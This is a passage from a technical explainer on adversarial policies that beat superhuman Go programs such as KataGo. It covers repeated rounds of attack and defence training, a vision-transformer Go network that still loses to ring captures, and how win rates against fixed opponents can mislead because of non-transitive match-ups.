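$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82+0.18}\approx 0.90.$$

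The researchers settled on this share after training the 2022 network on ten different mixtures. With 80% self-play data or less, the network often became much weaker against a frozen copy of itself. With 95% or more, it took longer to learn to beat the adversary. They also made each adjustment to the network's weights one tenth the size of KataGo's default, because the default caused a large initial drop in strength.

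The victim learns less from a game against the adversary than from one that starts with a ring on the board, because it must first play through the opening and the other moves leading up to the trap. But training against the adversary doesn't require anyone to write starting positions by hand.

During this training, the victim uses 300 visits per move and the adversary 600. About half of the adversary's visits run the victim's large network, so the two players need similar amounts of compute.

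The researchers stopped training each victim when its win rate against the adversary levelled off. They chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate, preferring one whose neighbouring checkpoints had also done well. They were less consistent with the adversaries, but usually stopped training one when it won most of its games at a chosen level of search or used up its budget.

In the early rounds, each adversary first trained against half-trained versions of the new victim. In round 4, the adversary won only 3% of its games when it moved from a half-trained v4 to the finished one at 64 visits, and further practice against the half-trained version raised this only to 5%. It made progress once the researchers reduced the finished v4 to 4 visits. They suspect that starting this way would have saved 420 GPU-days, and they did so in every later round.

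| Round | GPU-days to train the victim | GPU-days to train the adversary | Most victim visits in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

### Why only the victims keep their old games

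KataGo trains on a sliding window of its most recent data, and the window grows with the total amount of data. The victims inherited the 2022 network's history of 2.9 billion positions, which gave them a window of about 68 million. Training all nine victims took 256 million steps, or about 64 million positions at KataGo's usual rate of four steps per position, so games against a0 were still in the window when v9 trained. The researchers had not planned this, but they think it helped the victims keep their ability to beat earlier adversaries.

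The adversaries had much shorter histories, which made their windows smaller, and they trained for longer in each round. All of an adversary's games from the previous round left its window within 132 million steps, and even the shortest adversary run lasted 150 million steps.

### Every victim against every adversary

Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every victim at several levels of search to see whether the victims and adversaries had lost any earlier abilities. The table below simplifies their results for the first three rounds, with the victim at 16 visits. Each cell shows the usual winner.

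| Victim | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | adversary | adversary | adversary | adversary |
| v1 | victim | adversary | adversary | adversary |
| v2 | victim | victim | adversary | adversary |
| v3 | victim | victim | victim | adversary |

Whichever player trained last usually wins. The rounds could have gone in circles instead, with v3 forgetting how to beat a0 while it learned to beat a2. A good explanation for why this didn't happen is that the victims' training window still included old games.

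The later adversaries no longer trained on old games, so those games can't explain their success against earlier victims. More likely, the weaknesses they exploit were already present in the earlier networks. Each defence removed one way of exploiting rings and left others in place.

The victims' defences were also imperfect. With 4 visits, the victims kept losing to adversaries they had trained against. With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary, but rarely all of them, even though the adversary plays Go very badly. The researchers trained v1 for another 47 GPU-days after its win rate had levelled off, hoping it would win every game.

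### The weak adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8

The adversaries a5, a6 and a8 are exceptions to the pattern. They did poorly even against the victims they had trained against, once those victims used 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues doubt that this means v5, v6 and v8 were especially robust, because a9 beats all nine victims even at 4,096 visits.

The researchers consider two other explanations. Finding a successful attack on these three victims may have taken more training, since a9 improved faster against v9 than the weak adversaries had against theirs. Or the weak adversaries may have kept refining the first attack that worked a little, and so missed better ones. It is unclear from the training runs which explanation is right, because the researchers changed several settings partway through round 9 and trained a9 for more than three times as many GPU-days as a6 or a8.

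These failures also affected the defence, because three victims (v6, v7 and v9) had a weak adversary as their new training opponent. In the last round, the victim won about 97% of its games against a8 throughout the run at 300 visits, the level at which it trained, but its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. The researchers say it isn't clear how much a victim learns from a weak adversary. The nine rounds therefore gave the victims less useful training than their number suggests.

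### How the rings changed

All nine adversaries win by capturing a ring. The stones inside the ring vary most:

- a1 places a small living group inside the ring and gets the victim to build a ring that has an eye.
- a2 builds a very large group inside.
- a4, a5 and a6 first mark out territory of their own, with the future bait at its edge. The victim then invades, cuts off the bait and closes the ring around it.
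- a7 and a8 put kos inside the ring, usually two or three for a7 and one for a8.
- a9 also used kos at first, then switched to a small diamond of four stones.

The rings also moved towards the centre of the board in rounds 3 and 4, and became larger in round 5.

A simplified version of a9's ring looks like this, with Black (X) as the victim:

```
    A B C D E
5   X X X X X
4   X . O . X
3   X O . O X
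2   X . O . X
1   X X X X X
```

In a sample game on the researchers' web page *Iterated adversarial training*, v9 uses 65,536 visits per move. The adversary finishes its diamond on move 39, and v9 has closed a ring around it by move 80. The adversary then lets the ring grow. It completes the outer encirclement on move 193, by which time the ring cannot be saved, and captures the ring on move 231.

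The nine versions of the attack look almost the same to a person, and Tseng and colleagues think that someone who knows how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The victims didn't generalise in this way. The last victim, v9, had trained against rings around large groups, small groups and kos, but it still lost to a ring around a diamond.

### Three attacks on the final victim

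The researchers tested v9 against a9 and against two adversaries that had taken no part in the nine rounds. All three adversaries used 600 visits per move.

| Adversary | Training continued from | Total GPU-days | Share of v9's training compute | Win rate against v9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Atari | Early checkpoint of the original adversary | 1,401 | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
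| Stalling | Original adversary | 2,434 | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The 28,296 GPU-days that the researchers assign to v9 include about 6,300 that went into the adversaries it trained against. If we count only the training of the 2022 network and the nine victims, the shares rise to about 33%, 6% and 11%.

The atari adversary comes closest to an attack by an outsider. Like the gift adversary, it started from a checkpoint that did not yet use rings. It then trained directly against v9, with no access to the eight earlier victims. After about 500 GPU-days, it won more than 60% of its games against v9 at 256 visits. This took less compute than the original adversary needed to beat the undefended network.

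Its method relies on the *bamboo joint*, two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. In this example, Black is v9:

```
    A B C D
3   O X X O
2   O . . O
1   O X X O
```

Players like this shape because the opponent can't separate the pairs there. If White plays B2, Black connects at C2, and if White plays C2, Black connects at B2. But either exchange uses up two of Black's liberties. This is harmless when the group has plenty of others. If the black stones belong to a surrounded ring with only one other liberty, White fills it on the next move and captures the whole ring.

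The atari adversary gets v9 to build several bamboo joints into one large ring, then threatens to split them. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, so v9 could save the ring by capturing some of them. In the sample game, the ring takes shape by move 102, and the adversary spends more than a hundred moves enclosing it. The threats begin on move 217, and v9, playing White, connects on moves 218, 220 and 222 but loses the ring on move 223.

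The stalling adversary passes on its first few turns and, in its sample game, places its first stone on move 9. When the adversary passes as Black, v9 could pass too and win through komi, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Changing that setting defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black. The researchers think that an adversary trained against the changed setting would probably have found another ring attack.

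The researchers don't know what the passes achieve. The passes might confuse the network by leaving an unusual number of stones on the board, or they might suit the adversary's habit of building long groups near the edge. This adversary's rings appear in much the same places as those of the original adversary, even though v9 had learned to resist the original in round 1.

Both of these adversaries nearly always lose to v9 at 4,096 visits. They use 600 visits themselves, so the researchers tested whether they beat v9 at 512 visits only by searching more. With v9 still at 512 visits, the atari adversary won 13% of its games without any search, and the stalling adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

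More search thus gives v9 real protection against these two attacks, but not against every attack. The adversary a9 trained against v9 at no more than 512 visits, yet it won 42% of its games when v9 used 128 times as many. The researchers can't explain why only some attacks keep working when the victim searches heavily. More training may make an attack more robust, or the outcome may depend on where an adversary's training starts and which opponents it faces during training.

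It is also hard to say whether the atari adversary would have got further. Its progress had stalled by the end, but the original adversary also stalled for a while before it began to beat victims that searched heavily.

### The cost in ordinary strength

At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network wins 66% of its games against v9. Tseng and colleagues estimate v9's rating at 5,017, which is 107 points below that network. The two figures agree, since a lead of 107 points predicts a win rate of

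$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-107/400}}\approx 65\%.$$

The loss matters little to someone who only wants a program that plays better than people, because v9 is still more than 1,100 points above the highest rating a person has reached. It matters more to KataGo's developers, who train for maximum strength.

The games against adversaries may not have caused all of the loss of strength. To simplify the experiment, the researchers trained the victims under a single set of rules and turned off many features of KataGo's self-play, including handicap games and random komi. Some of these features may have contributed to the 2022 network's strength.

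The loss of strength comes from training a network of limited size in this way. The result does not show that every Go program must give up strength to become robust, since a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

### Would a larger collection of attacks be enough?

Training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victims to resist them. This ratio uses the researchers' estimate of the compute a1 would have needed with better settings. With the compute they actually used, the ratio is about 20. If we instead leave out a9, which no victim trained against, and the 420 GPU-days that they think they wasted in round 4, it falls to about 13.

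*Adversarial policies in Go* presents the small amount of compute needed for defence as the one encouraging result. Learning to resist a known attack took an average of about 31 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a Go program might become fully robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks, if researchers can find new ones using less compute.

Successive victims got better at resisting the continuous adversary, which had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, even though it took no part in the nine rounds. The last victim, v9, lost only 5% of its games against it. *Beyond the Board* says the robustness does not carry over to unseen adversaries, which is too pessimistic in this case. But the improvement stopped after v4, so the last five rounds added no measurable resistance to this attack.

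Without having trained against the December 2023 network, a9 beat it in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. That network had learned from positions collected by Wu and online players, while v9 had learned from games against trained adversaries. Both were vulnerable to the same attack, even though they were trained on quite different collections of rings.

The variety of adversaries may therefore matter more than their number. Each of the nine began as a copy of the one before, so they probably explored similar strategies. The atari adversary, which started from a much earlier checkpoint, found a kind of ring that none of them had used. But other starting points can fail. When the researchers started an adversary from the 2022 network's own weights and trained it against that network, its win rate didn't rise in 50 million steps.

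Compute is the other obstacle. The nine attacks took an average of about 570 GPU-days each. Nobody knows whether a hundred more would be enough, but at that rate they would take about 57,000 GPU-days, well over the 41,511 used to train KataGo's May 2024 network.

Tseng and colleagues mention *latent adversarial training* as a possible way to save compute. This method searches for small changes to a network's internal values that make the network fail, which could be much faster than training an adversary to play whole games. It would help in Go only if the failures it finds resemble those a real opponent can cause.

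Their proposal is still plausible, since they tested it with only nine closely related attacks, several of them weak. But so far the victim programs have learned to resist particular rings much more easily than rings in general.

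## Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer

Positional and iterated adversarial training both changed KataGo's training data but kept the network convolutional. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also use convolutional networks, and the closed-source programs Golaxy and FineArt probably do too. Tseng and colleagues thought these programs were more likely to misjudge rings for a shared reason than for separate ones, and the convolutional design was an obvious possible cause. They tested this by training a Go program that used a *vision transformer* instead of a convolutional network, then attacking it.

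### Why a ring could defeat a convolutional network

The hypothesis comes from David Wu's suggestion, described earlier, that KataGo counts a group's liberties by running totals, which move one stone per layer.

A group of 16 stones with three liberties can form a line or a ring. In a line, a count that starts at one end reaches three and stops at the other end. In a ring, the count returns to its starting point after 16 layers and keeps going, reaching six after the second lap and nine after the third. The 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks with about two such layers each, enough for five laps. By then, a ring in serious danger would seem to have 15 liberties.

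In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu explains why training might never correct such a rule. The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. A rule that also handled large rings would use more of the network's capacity and would rarely change the result of a training game.

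Miscounting may not be the whole explanation. KataGo's input already marks every group that has one, two or three liberties, yet KataGo often predicts a win until one move before it loses the ring. Wu more broadly attributes the weakness to convolution combined with a shortage of large rings in the training data. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer can test the part about convolution, though Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

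### What the transformer changes

A vision transformer cuts the board into small patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch gathers information from all the others through a step called *attention*:

$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that patch $j$ supplies, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight of that information for patch $i$. The weight is large when $q_i$, which encodes the kind of information relevant to patch $i$, matches $k_j$, which encodes what patch $j$ contains. The network computes $q$, $k$ and $v$ from each patch's numbers using parameters learned in training, and $d$ is the number of entries in each of $q$ and $k$.

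In a transformer, stones on opposite sides of a ring can influence each other within a single layer. In principle, the network could add up a group's liberties without passing a total around the ring, but training doesn't require it to do so. If a simpler rule gives the right answer in nearly every training game, a transformer may learn that rule, just as a convolutional network may.

KataGo's convolutional network can also send information across the board in one step, through the global pooling described earlier. But pooling gives every point the same summary of the whole board, whereas attention weights the other patches separately for each patch.

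Tseng and colleagues used patches of two by two points. They padded the board to 20 by 20 so that it divided evenly into 100 patches. Their network has 16 layers and keeps KataGo's inputs and output layers, so only the body is new.

They trained the transformer from random weights for 563 V100 GPU-days, following a recipe similar to KataGo's. It learned only from its own self-play games. This matters for the hypothesis because a transformer trained on KataGo's games might have copied KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

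### How strong the transformer is

The transformer is weaker than a convolutional network given the same compute per move. Based on games against KataGo, the researchers' web page *Vision transformer* estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits. That equals the highest rating a person has reached, and the page describes the program as just short of superhuman at this setting. KataGo's December 2023 network passes the best humans with only 64 visits.

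Part of the reason is that the transformer was trained with only 2.6% of the compute used for the 2022 KataGo network. It also seems to learn more slowly. The original 2019 KataGo overtook the best open-source programs of its time with slightly less compute than the transformer used, but the transformer needs a great deal of search to play at the level of a top professional.

The researchers also tested the transformer against people. It ranked among the top players on the Go server KGS, where it also beat several KataGo bots. The researchers then arranged three games against professionals, in which it used 65,536 visits per move. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after falling behind in a complicated corner opening called the *flying dagger*. Li agreed to avoid this opening in a rematch, which the transformer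 won by 4 points.

The three games, together with the other results, are good evidence that the program plays at a strong professional level. The games can't show that it is superhuman, because there were only three and one was played with an opening ruled out in advance. A strong professional level is enough to test the hypothesis, since even an amateur can save a threatened ring.

The loss to Li involved the flying dagger, a known weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had corrected it by training on hand-written positions, which the transformer's training did not include. The flying dagger was thus a second kind of position that gave both convolutional programs and the transformer trouble.

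### Attacks on the transformer

The original cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo's convolutional network. Without further training, it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is close to its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo, though the transformer used much less search and was probably below top human level. Tony Wang argued that even a few wins against ELF OpenGo indicated a real flaw, and the same argument applies to the transformer. The adversary's four sample wins on the researchers' page were by 86.5 to 130.5 points.

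Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer. The new version won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, twice the number at which the researchers judged it to be just below superhuman level. The adversary still wins by capturing rings, but it tends to build small groups inside them and fill most of the board with stones.

In one sample game, the adversary starts its inner group in the centre on move 17, and the transformer closes a ring around it on move 248. On move 255, the transformer captures the stones inside, which is the defence that Tseng and colleagues recommend. But the adversary plays back into the empty space and builds a new group there. By move 283 the ring can no longer be saved, and the adversary captures it on move 335.

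Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. By move 56 he had a loosely surrounded square of stones, and he then enclosed the ring that formed around it. As in his big-ring game against KataGo, he gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties. The ring could not be saved after move 208, and the program resigned on move 244. This is a single published game, so it doesn't show how often he would succeed.

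The transformer also misjudges rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. These boards have only 36 patches, and each layer connects all of them, so the distance information has to travel is unlikely to explain the error.

The adversary's training took 2,632 GPU-days in total, 4.7 times as much as the transformer's. Most of this went into training the original adversary, from which the new one started, but the new training alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's training compute. With the full 2,632 GPU-days, an attacker could probably have trained an ordinary Go program stronger than the transformer. The attack therefore does not show that the transformer can be exploited with little compute.

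How the adversary wins matters more to the question about convolution than the resources the attack requires. A weak player beats a professional-level program by capturing a ring of stones that an amateur could have saved. The body of the losing program contains no convolutional network, so convolution is not necessary for the weakness.

*Vision transformer* makes a slightly stronger claim, that the result rules out convolution as the root cause. This holds if all these programs fail for the same reason. But the two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons, and convolution could still make the mistake worse. Testing whether it does would require comparing networks that differ in design but have the same training.

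### A network that mixes both designs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. It treats each point of the board as its own patch, so it doesn't merge neighbouring stones.

Ju and colleagues first compared designs on a 9-by-9 board, using networks of six blocks trained by self-play. Each network played 2,000 games against older KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. The purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games, the pure transformer 39.9%, and the best mixture of the two 60.8%. The pure transformer takes more than twice as long as the convolutional network to evaluate a position, so it could search less in the time allowed. Ju and colleagues also think it lacked the convolutional layers needed to recognise local patterns.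 Both points are consistent with the modest strength of Tseng and colleagues' transformer.

For the full-sized board, they trained two networks of ten blocks, one purely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks. To save compute, they trained both on a million games between strong amateurs instead of on self-play. They tested both networks on 24 games containing rings that the original adversary had played against KataGo.

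One test measured how well each network predicts who will own the ring at the end of the game. Predictions range from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the score is the average squared error. A perfect prediction scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 4, and always predicting 0 would score 1. The convolutional network averaged 2.58, and the hybrid averaged 1.07.

This is a large improvement, but the hybrid is still no better on average than a network that favours neither side. In 11 of the 24 games its error was above 1, compared with 20 games for the convolutional network.

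In the second test, each network took over KataGo's side from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board, and played 30 games from each position against the original adversary. The adversary won 70.4% of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.9% of its 720 games against the hybrid. The hybrid did better from every position, but the adversary's win rate against it ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the position.

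General playing strength probably explains little of this difference. Against four older KataGo networks, the hybrid won 60.9% of its games and the convolutional network 53.6%, a gap of only about 50 rating points. The hybrid was also better at predicting the outcome of *ladders*, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. It was right in 80% of test positions, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. This suggests the transformer blocks help with patterns that span long distances, including rings.

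### Fixed positions and freshly trained attacks

The 23.9% does not measure how often a determined attacker would beat the hybrid. The adversary in these games had learned to trap KataGo and never trained against the hybrid. The games also started from positions it had led KataGo into. In games from an empty board, the hybrid might avoid such positions, or an adversary might learn to lead it into worse ones.

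Earlier results show how much further training can change the picture:

| Network | Original adversary | Adversary trained further against this network |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Tseng and colleagues' transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Ju and colleagues' hybrid | 23.9%, starting from rings | no result |

The first two networks looked almost safe until someone trained an adversary against them. The hybrid's games began with the ring already in place, so its higher figure doesn't mean it is weaker than the other two.

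Fixed positions are better suited to comparing two networks, because both face the same problems and neither benefits when an adversary fails to set up its trap. The comparison here supports only the conclusion that, with the same training games, a network that includes transformer blocks judges this set of rings better than a purely convolutional one. The comparison involved only one network of each kind, and the 720 games came from 24 positions, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the number of games suggests.

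### What else could cause the weakness

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program has little incentive to explore when its opponent is identical to it. Wang had raised the same possibility on LessWrong, noting that some multi-agent researchers consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable.

The transformer experiment is compatible with this explanation but does not test it, because the transformer also learned by self-play. The results of Ju and colleagues count somewhat against it. Their convolutional network learned from human games rather than self-play, yet it usually misjudged who would own the ring. Self-play is therefore not necessary for the weakness either.

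Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play games, so Wu's point about the shortage of examples is better supported than his point about convolution. Within two months of adding ring positions to KataGo's training, he saw its predictions change dramatically in many of these cases, even though the network was still convolutional. Self-play may still contribute by keeping such rings rare.

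But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the victims in iterated adversarial training were trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones. This suggests a broader problem with deep learning, in which a network learns a rule that fits its training examples without learning the concept a person would take from them. This explanation is hard to test, because every program in these experiments uses a deep network. It also doesn't explain why rings in particular cause so much trouble.

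The transformer may also have been too small or trained too little. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would evaluate rings correctly. More training alone did not achieve this in convolutional networks, since the 2022 network had almost 40 times the transformer's training compute and still failed. But more training might help a transformer, and 563 GPU-days of it were too few to find out.

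Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time. To test the role of self-play, they could train the same network once against copies of itself and once against a varied population of opponents. To test the role of size, they could train a much larger transformer on games without added ring positions. Analyzing the transformer's activations would also help, since Wang and colleagues analyzed only those of convolutional networks.

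KataGo's own transformers partly address the objection about size and training. KataGo's developers described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks, and added in September 2026 that training problems were probably still holding them back.

An attack on these networks would show whether a far stronger transformer still loses to rings. If the attack failed, the reason would be unclear. The first of these transformers came out before KataGo used any for self-play, so they presumably learned from games played by convolutional networks. Those games probably included some that started from Wu's ring positions, so the attack could have failed because of these extra examples rather than the new design.

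## What a win rate against a fixed opponent measures

A program that learns by self-play wins about half its games whether or not it improves, because its opponent is a current copy of itself. To detect progress, researchers play it against an opponent that does not change, called an *anchor*. If the program's win rate against the anchor rises from 40% one month to 70% the next, the program seems to have improved, because the anchor is the same as before.

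A high win rate against a fixed opponent doesn't show that a program is good at Go in general. Training raised the cyclic adversary's win rate against a frozen KataGo at 4,096 visits from almost nothing to more than 95%, but the trained adversary loses to novices.

### The rating that 97.3% implies

The Elo formula turns a win rate into a difference in rating. For the adversary's 97.3% against KataGo, it gives

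$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.973}{0.027}\approx 623 \text{ points}.$$

Wang and colleagues estimate the 2022 network's rating at about 4,500 with 512 playouts per move, and it is stronger with the 4,096 visits it used in these games. The adversary's rating should therefore be above 5,100. The best human player at the time was rated 3,845, so even they should beat the adversary less than once in 1,500 games.

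The adversary ranked at only about 17 kyu when it played people. GNU Go, an older program, ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on the same server, and by Wang and colleagues' figures Lee Sedol is about 2,070 rating points stronger than GNU Go. Games against people therefore place the adversary more than 2,000 points below a top professional, while games against KataGo place it more than 1,200 points above the best one. These two results are too far apart to be explained by ordinary rating error.

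### Strength and match-ups

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, provide the mathematics for separating general strength from success against particular opponents. They start from the *log-odds* of a match. If $P(v,w)$ is the probability that player $v$ beats player $w$, the log-odds are

$$\phi(v,w)=\ln\frac{P(v,w)}{1-P(v,w)}.$$

This is 0 for an even match and positive when $v$ is the favourite. Swapping the players changes only the sign. One unit equals about 174 Elo points.

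Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every player has a rating $f$ such that $\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$. This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in each match, so additive ratings would give A odds of 9 to 1 against C, a win rate of 90%. If A beats C only 80% of the time, the three players don't form a loop, but no set of ratings fits their results exactly. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often like this. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), Elo ratings can even predict the wrong favourite in a game without loops.

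The theorem that matters here splits every game into a transitive part and a cyclic part:

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)+c(v,w).$$

The rating $f(v)$ is the average of $v$'s log-odds against all players. The cyclic part $c$ is what the ratings don't explain, and it averages to zero for each player. So a player that does better than its rating predicts against some opponents must do worse than predicted against others.

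Now take two players $x$ and $y$, or two versions of the same program, and compare their results against one anchor $K$:

$$\phi(x,K)-\phi(y,K)=\big[f(x)-f(y)\big]+\big[c(x,K)-c(y,K)\big].$$

The rating of the anchor $K$ cancels out when we compare two players' results against it. If the cyclic part is zero everywhere, the comparison gives exactly the difference in the players' strength, and any anchor would give the same answer. Otherwise, the comparison also depends on how well each player's style works against $K$. If a program's score against $K$ rises, the program may have become stronger, learned to exploit $K$, or both, and we cannot tell which from games against $K$ alone.

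### A worked example with three players

The example below applies this to the adversary, KataGo, and an amateur. Only the adversary's 97.3% win rate was measured; the other two are assumptions chosen to be consistent with the games.

| Match | Win rate | Log-odds | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part | Win rate the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 97.3% | 3.585 | −1.444 | 5.029 | 19% |
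| KataGo against amateur | 99.9% (assumed) | 6.907 | 1.878 | 5.029 | 87% |
| Amateur against adversary | 99% (assumed) | 4.595 | −0.434 | 5.029 | 39% |

Each rating is an average over all three players, counting zero for a player against itself. The adversary's rating is $(0+3.585-4.595)/3=-0.337$, KataGo's is 1.107, and the amateur's is −0.771.

The ratings correctly rank KataGo as the strongest of the three. But they predict that the adversary will beat KataGo only 19% of the time, and they make the adversary a slight favourite against an amateur who almost always wins. In every match, the cyclic part is larger than the difference in ratings.

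The 19% depends on the assumed win rates. If KataGo beat the amateur in 99.99% of games, the prediction would fall to 10%. If all three win rates were 97.3%, the three players would have equal ratings, and the prediction would be 50%. But no ratings could reproduce all three assumed win rates. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that ratings can do this only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero. Here they add up to 15.09, or about 2,620 Elo points. The adversary would have to be rated 623 points above KataGo, the amateur 798 points above the adversary, and KataGo 1,200 points above the amateur.

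The ratings also depend on who else is in the group, because each is an average over its members. Adding identical copies of one player changes the predictions a great deal, even though nobody's play has changed:

| Group | Predicted win rate, adversary against KataGo | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 19% | KataGo |
| Ten amateurs, one adversary, one KataGo | 0.01% | KataGo |
| Ten KataGos, one adversary, one amateur | 91% | Adversary |

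Testing only against a fixed KataGo is like adding more and more copies of KataGo to the group. The predicted win rate approaches 97.3%, and the adversary's rating approaches 623 points above KataGo's. The amateur's games against the adversary no longer affect the result.

Before anyone trained the adversary, the results gave little sign of such a loop. KataGo beat people and other programs, and a single rating for each player seemed to describe the results well. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who appears dominated may always turn out to be part of a loop that observers have only partly seen. For example, someone who has only watched paper beat rock would rate paper as stronger and have no reason to suspect that scissors exist.

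### Is strong play an exception?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gave a theoretical reason to expect few such loops around a program as strong as KataGo. It compares games that people enjoy to a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of loops among players of that strength. In the wide middle, many styles of play are about equally good, and each beats some of the others. Towards the tip, fewer styles remain, and skill decides most results.

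Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has an enormous number of loops. Their proof divides the board into two halves of 180 points each, leaving one point empty in the middle. Each player places stones only in their own half, in an order that encodes an identifying number. There are enough orders to transmit about 1,000 bits. Once both players know each other's number, they look up who should win in a prearranged table, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, so it can contain a loop of $2^{1000}$ strategies. These are absurd ways to play Go, and the researchers place them in the weak middle of the spinning top.

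The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments rather than a proof. For each game, the researchers created about a thousand players by running search programs with different settings and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. The expected shape appeared in every real game they tested, but their Go board was only 3 by 3 points. Later studies found the same shape in games from public servers. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used chess games from two online platforms, and *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

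Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against this picture, under which results between players as capable as KataGo should be mostly transitive. In the simplest version of the theory, everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. A loop cannot cross between layers, so KataGo, the adversary and the amateur who beats the adversary must all be in the same layer. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that real games are less tidy, and also propose a looser grouping, in which the first group is all the players used in a Nash equilibrium. With the win rates in the example above, that equilibrium uses the amateur 32% of the time and KataGo 34%, so all three are again in the same group.

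This doesn't refute the claim that the tip is narrow. A perfect Go player would not be part of any loop, and KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its record against people suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues note that there is no simple way to measure the width of the top without searching the whole game tree. That makes their hypothesis hard to refute with a single program, because a defender can always reply that the program wasn't strong enough.

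The attack does refute a practical inference that many people might have drawn, that a program far better than any human must be close enough to the tip for loops not to matter. The experiments gave this inference little support anyway. Apart from a set of StarCraft programs from a learning system, the players were mostly search programs with varied settings or people playing ordinary games online. These players had not trained for months to beat one particular opponent.

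Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm that only has to beat a given set of opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat them. They mention weaknesses that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and argue that loops may cause more trouble for algorithms than for people.

### How the score rewards specialising

Wang and colleagues found this kind of specialisation in Go when they tested adversaries against older KataGo networks. They trained one adversary against the 2022 network and another against checkpoint 127, an older and weaker network, then tested both adversaries against both networks. Each did better against the network it had trained on, regardless of the amount of search, so the adversary trained on the 2022 network did better against the stronger opponent than the weaker one.

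The passing adversary's win rate against the 2022 network peaked at 99.9%, which by the Elo formula puts the adversary about 1,200 points above that network. Against checkpoint 127, an older and weaker network, its win rate fell to 22% during training, which puts it 220 points below that checkpoint. Someone who tested the adversary only against the 2022 network would have seen it improve steadily, but if they had tested it only against checkpoint 127, they would have concluded that training was making it worse.

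The cyclic adversary specialised too. At first it learned to beat an early 6-block network, but the same play did not work well against checkpoint 127 or the 2022 network. Its later attack on the 2022 network also worked against checkpoint 127, but not nearly as well against the 6-block network, the weakest of the three. A player who beat the 2022 network by playing good Go would have easily beaten the other two.

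A win rate close to 0% or 100% is also a poor measure of changes in an adversary's play. The passing adversary's average margin of victory kept growing after it was already winning almost every game against the 2022 network. The cyclic adversary at first lost nearly all its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but it lost by gradually smaller margins before its win rate suddenly rose. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where a much weaker opponent provides almost no learning signal because the result is nearly certain.

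Testing a defence against one fixed adversary can make the defended network look safer than it is, because each attack gives only a lower bound on the network's exploitability. KataGo's May 2023 network won all 50 of its games against the original adversary at 32 visits, but it lost nearly half its games at 4,096 visits after that adversary had trained further. Tseng and colleagues report that such training raised an adversary's win rate against a defended network from 0% to as high as 92%. In their repeated rounds of attack and defence, each network tended to beat the adversaries it had already met and lose to the next one.

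The adversary and the defended networks both got misleading scores because each was tested against the opponent its training had targeted.

### The chain behind KataGo's rating

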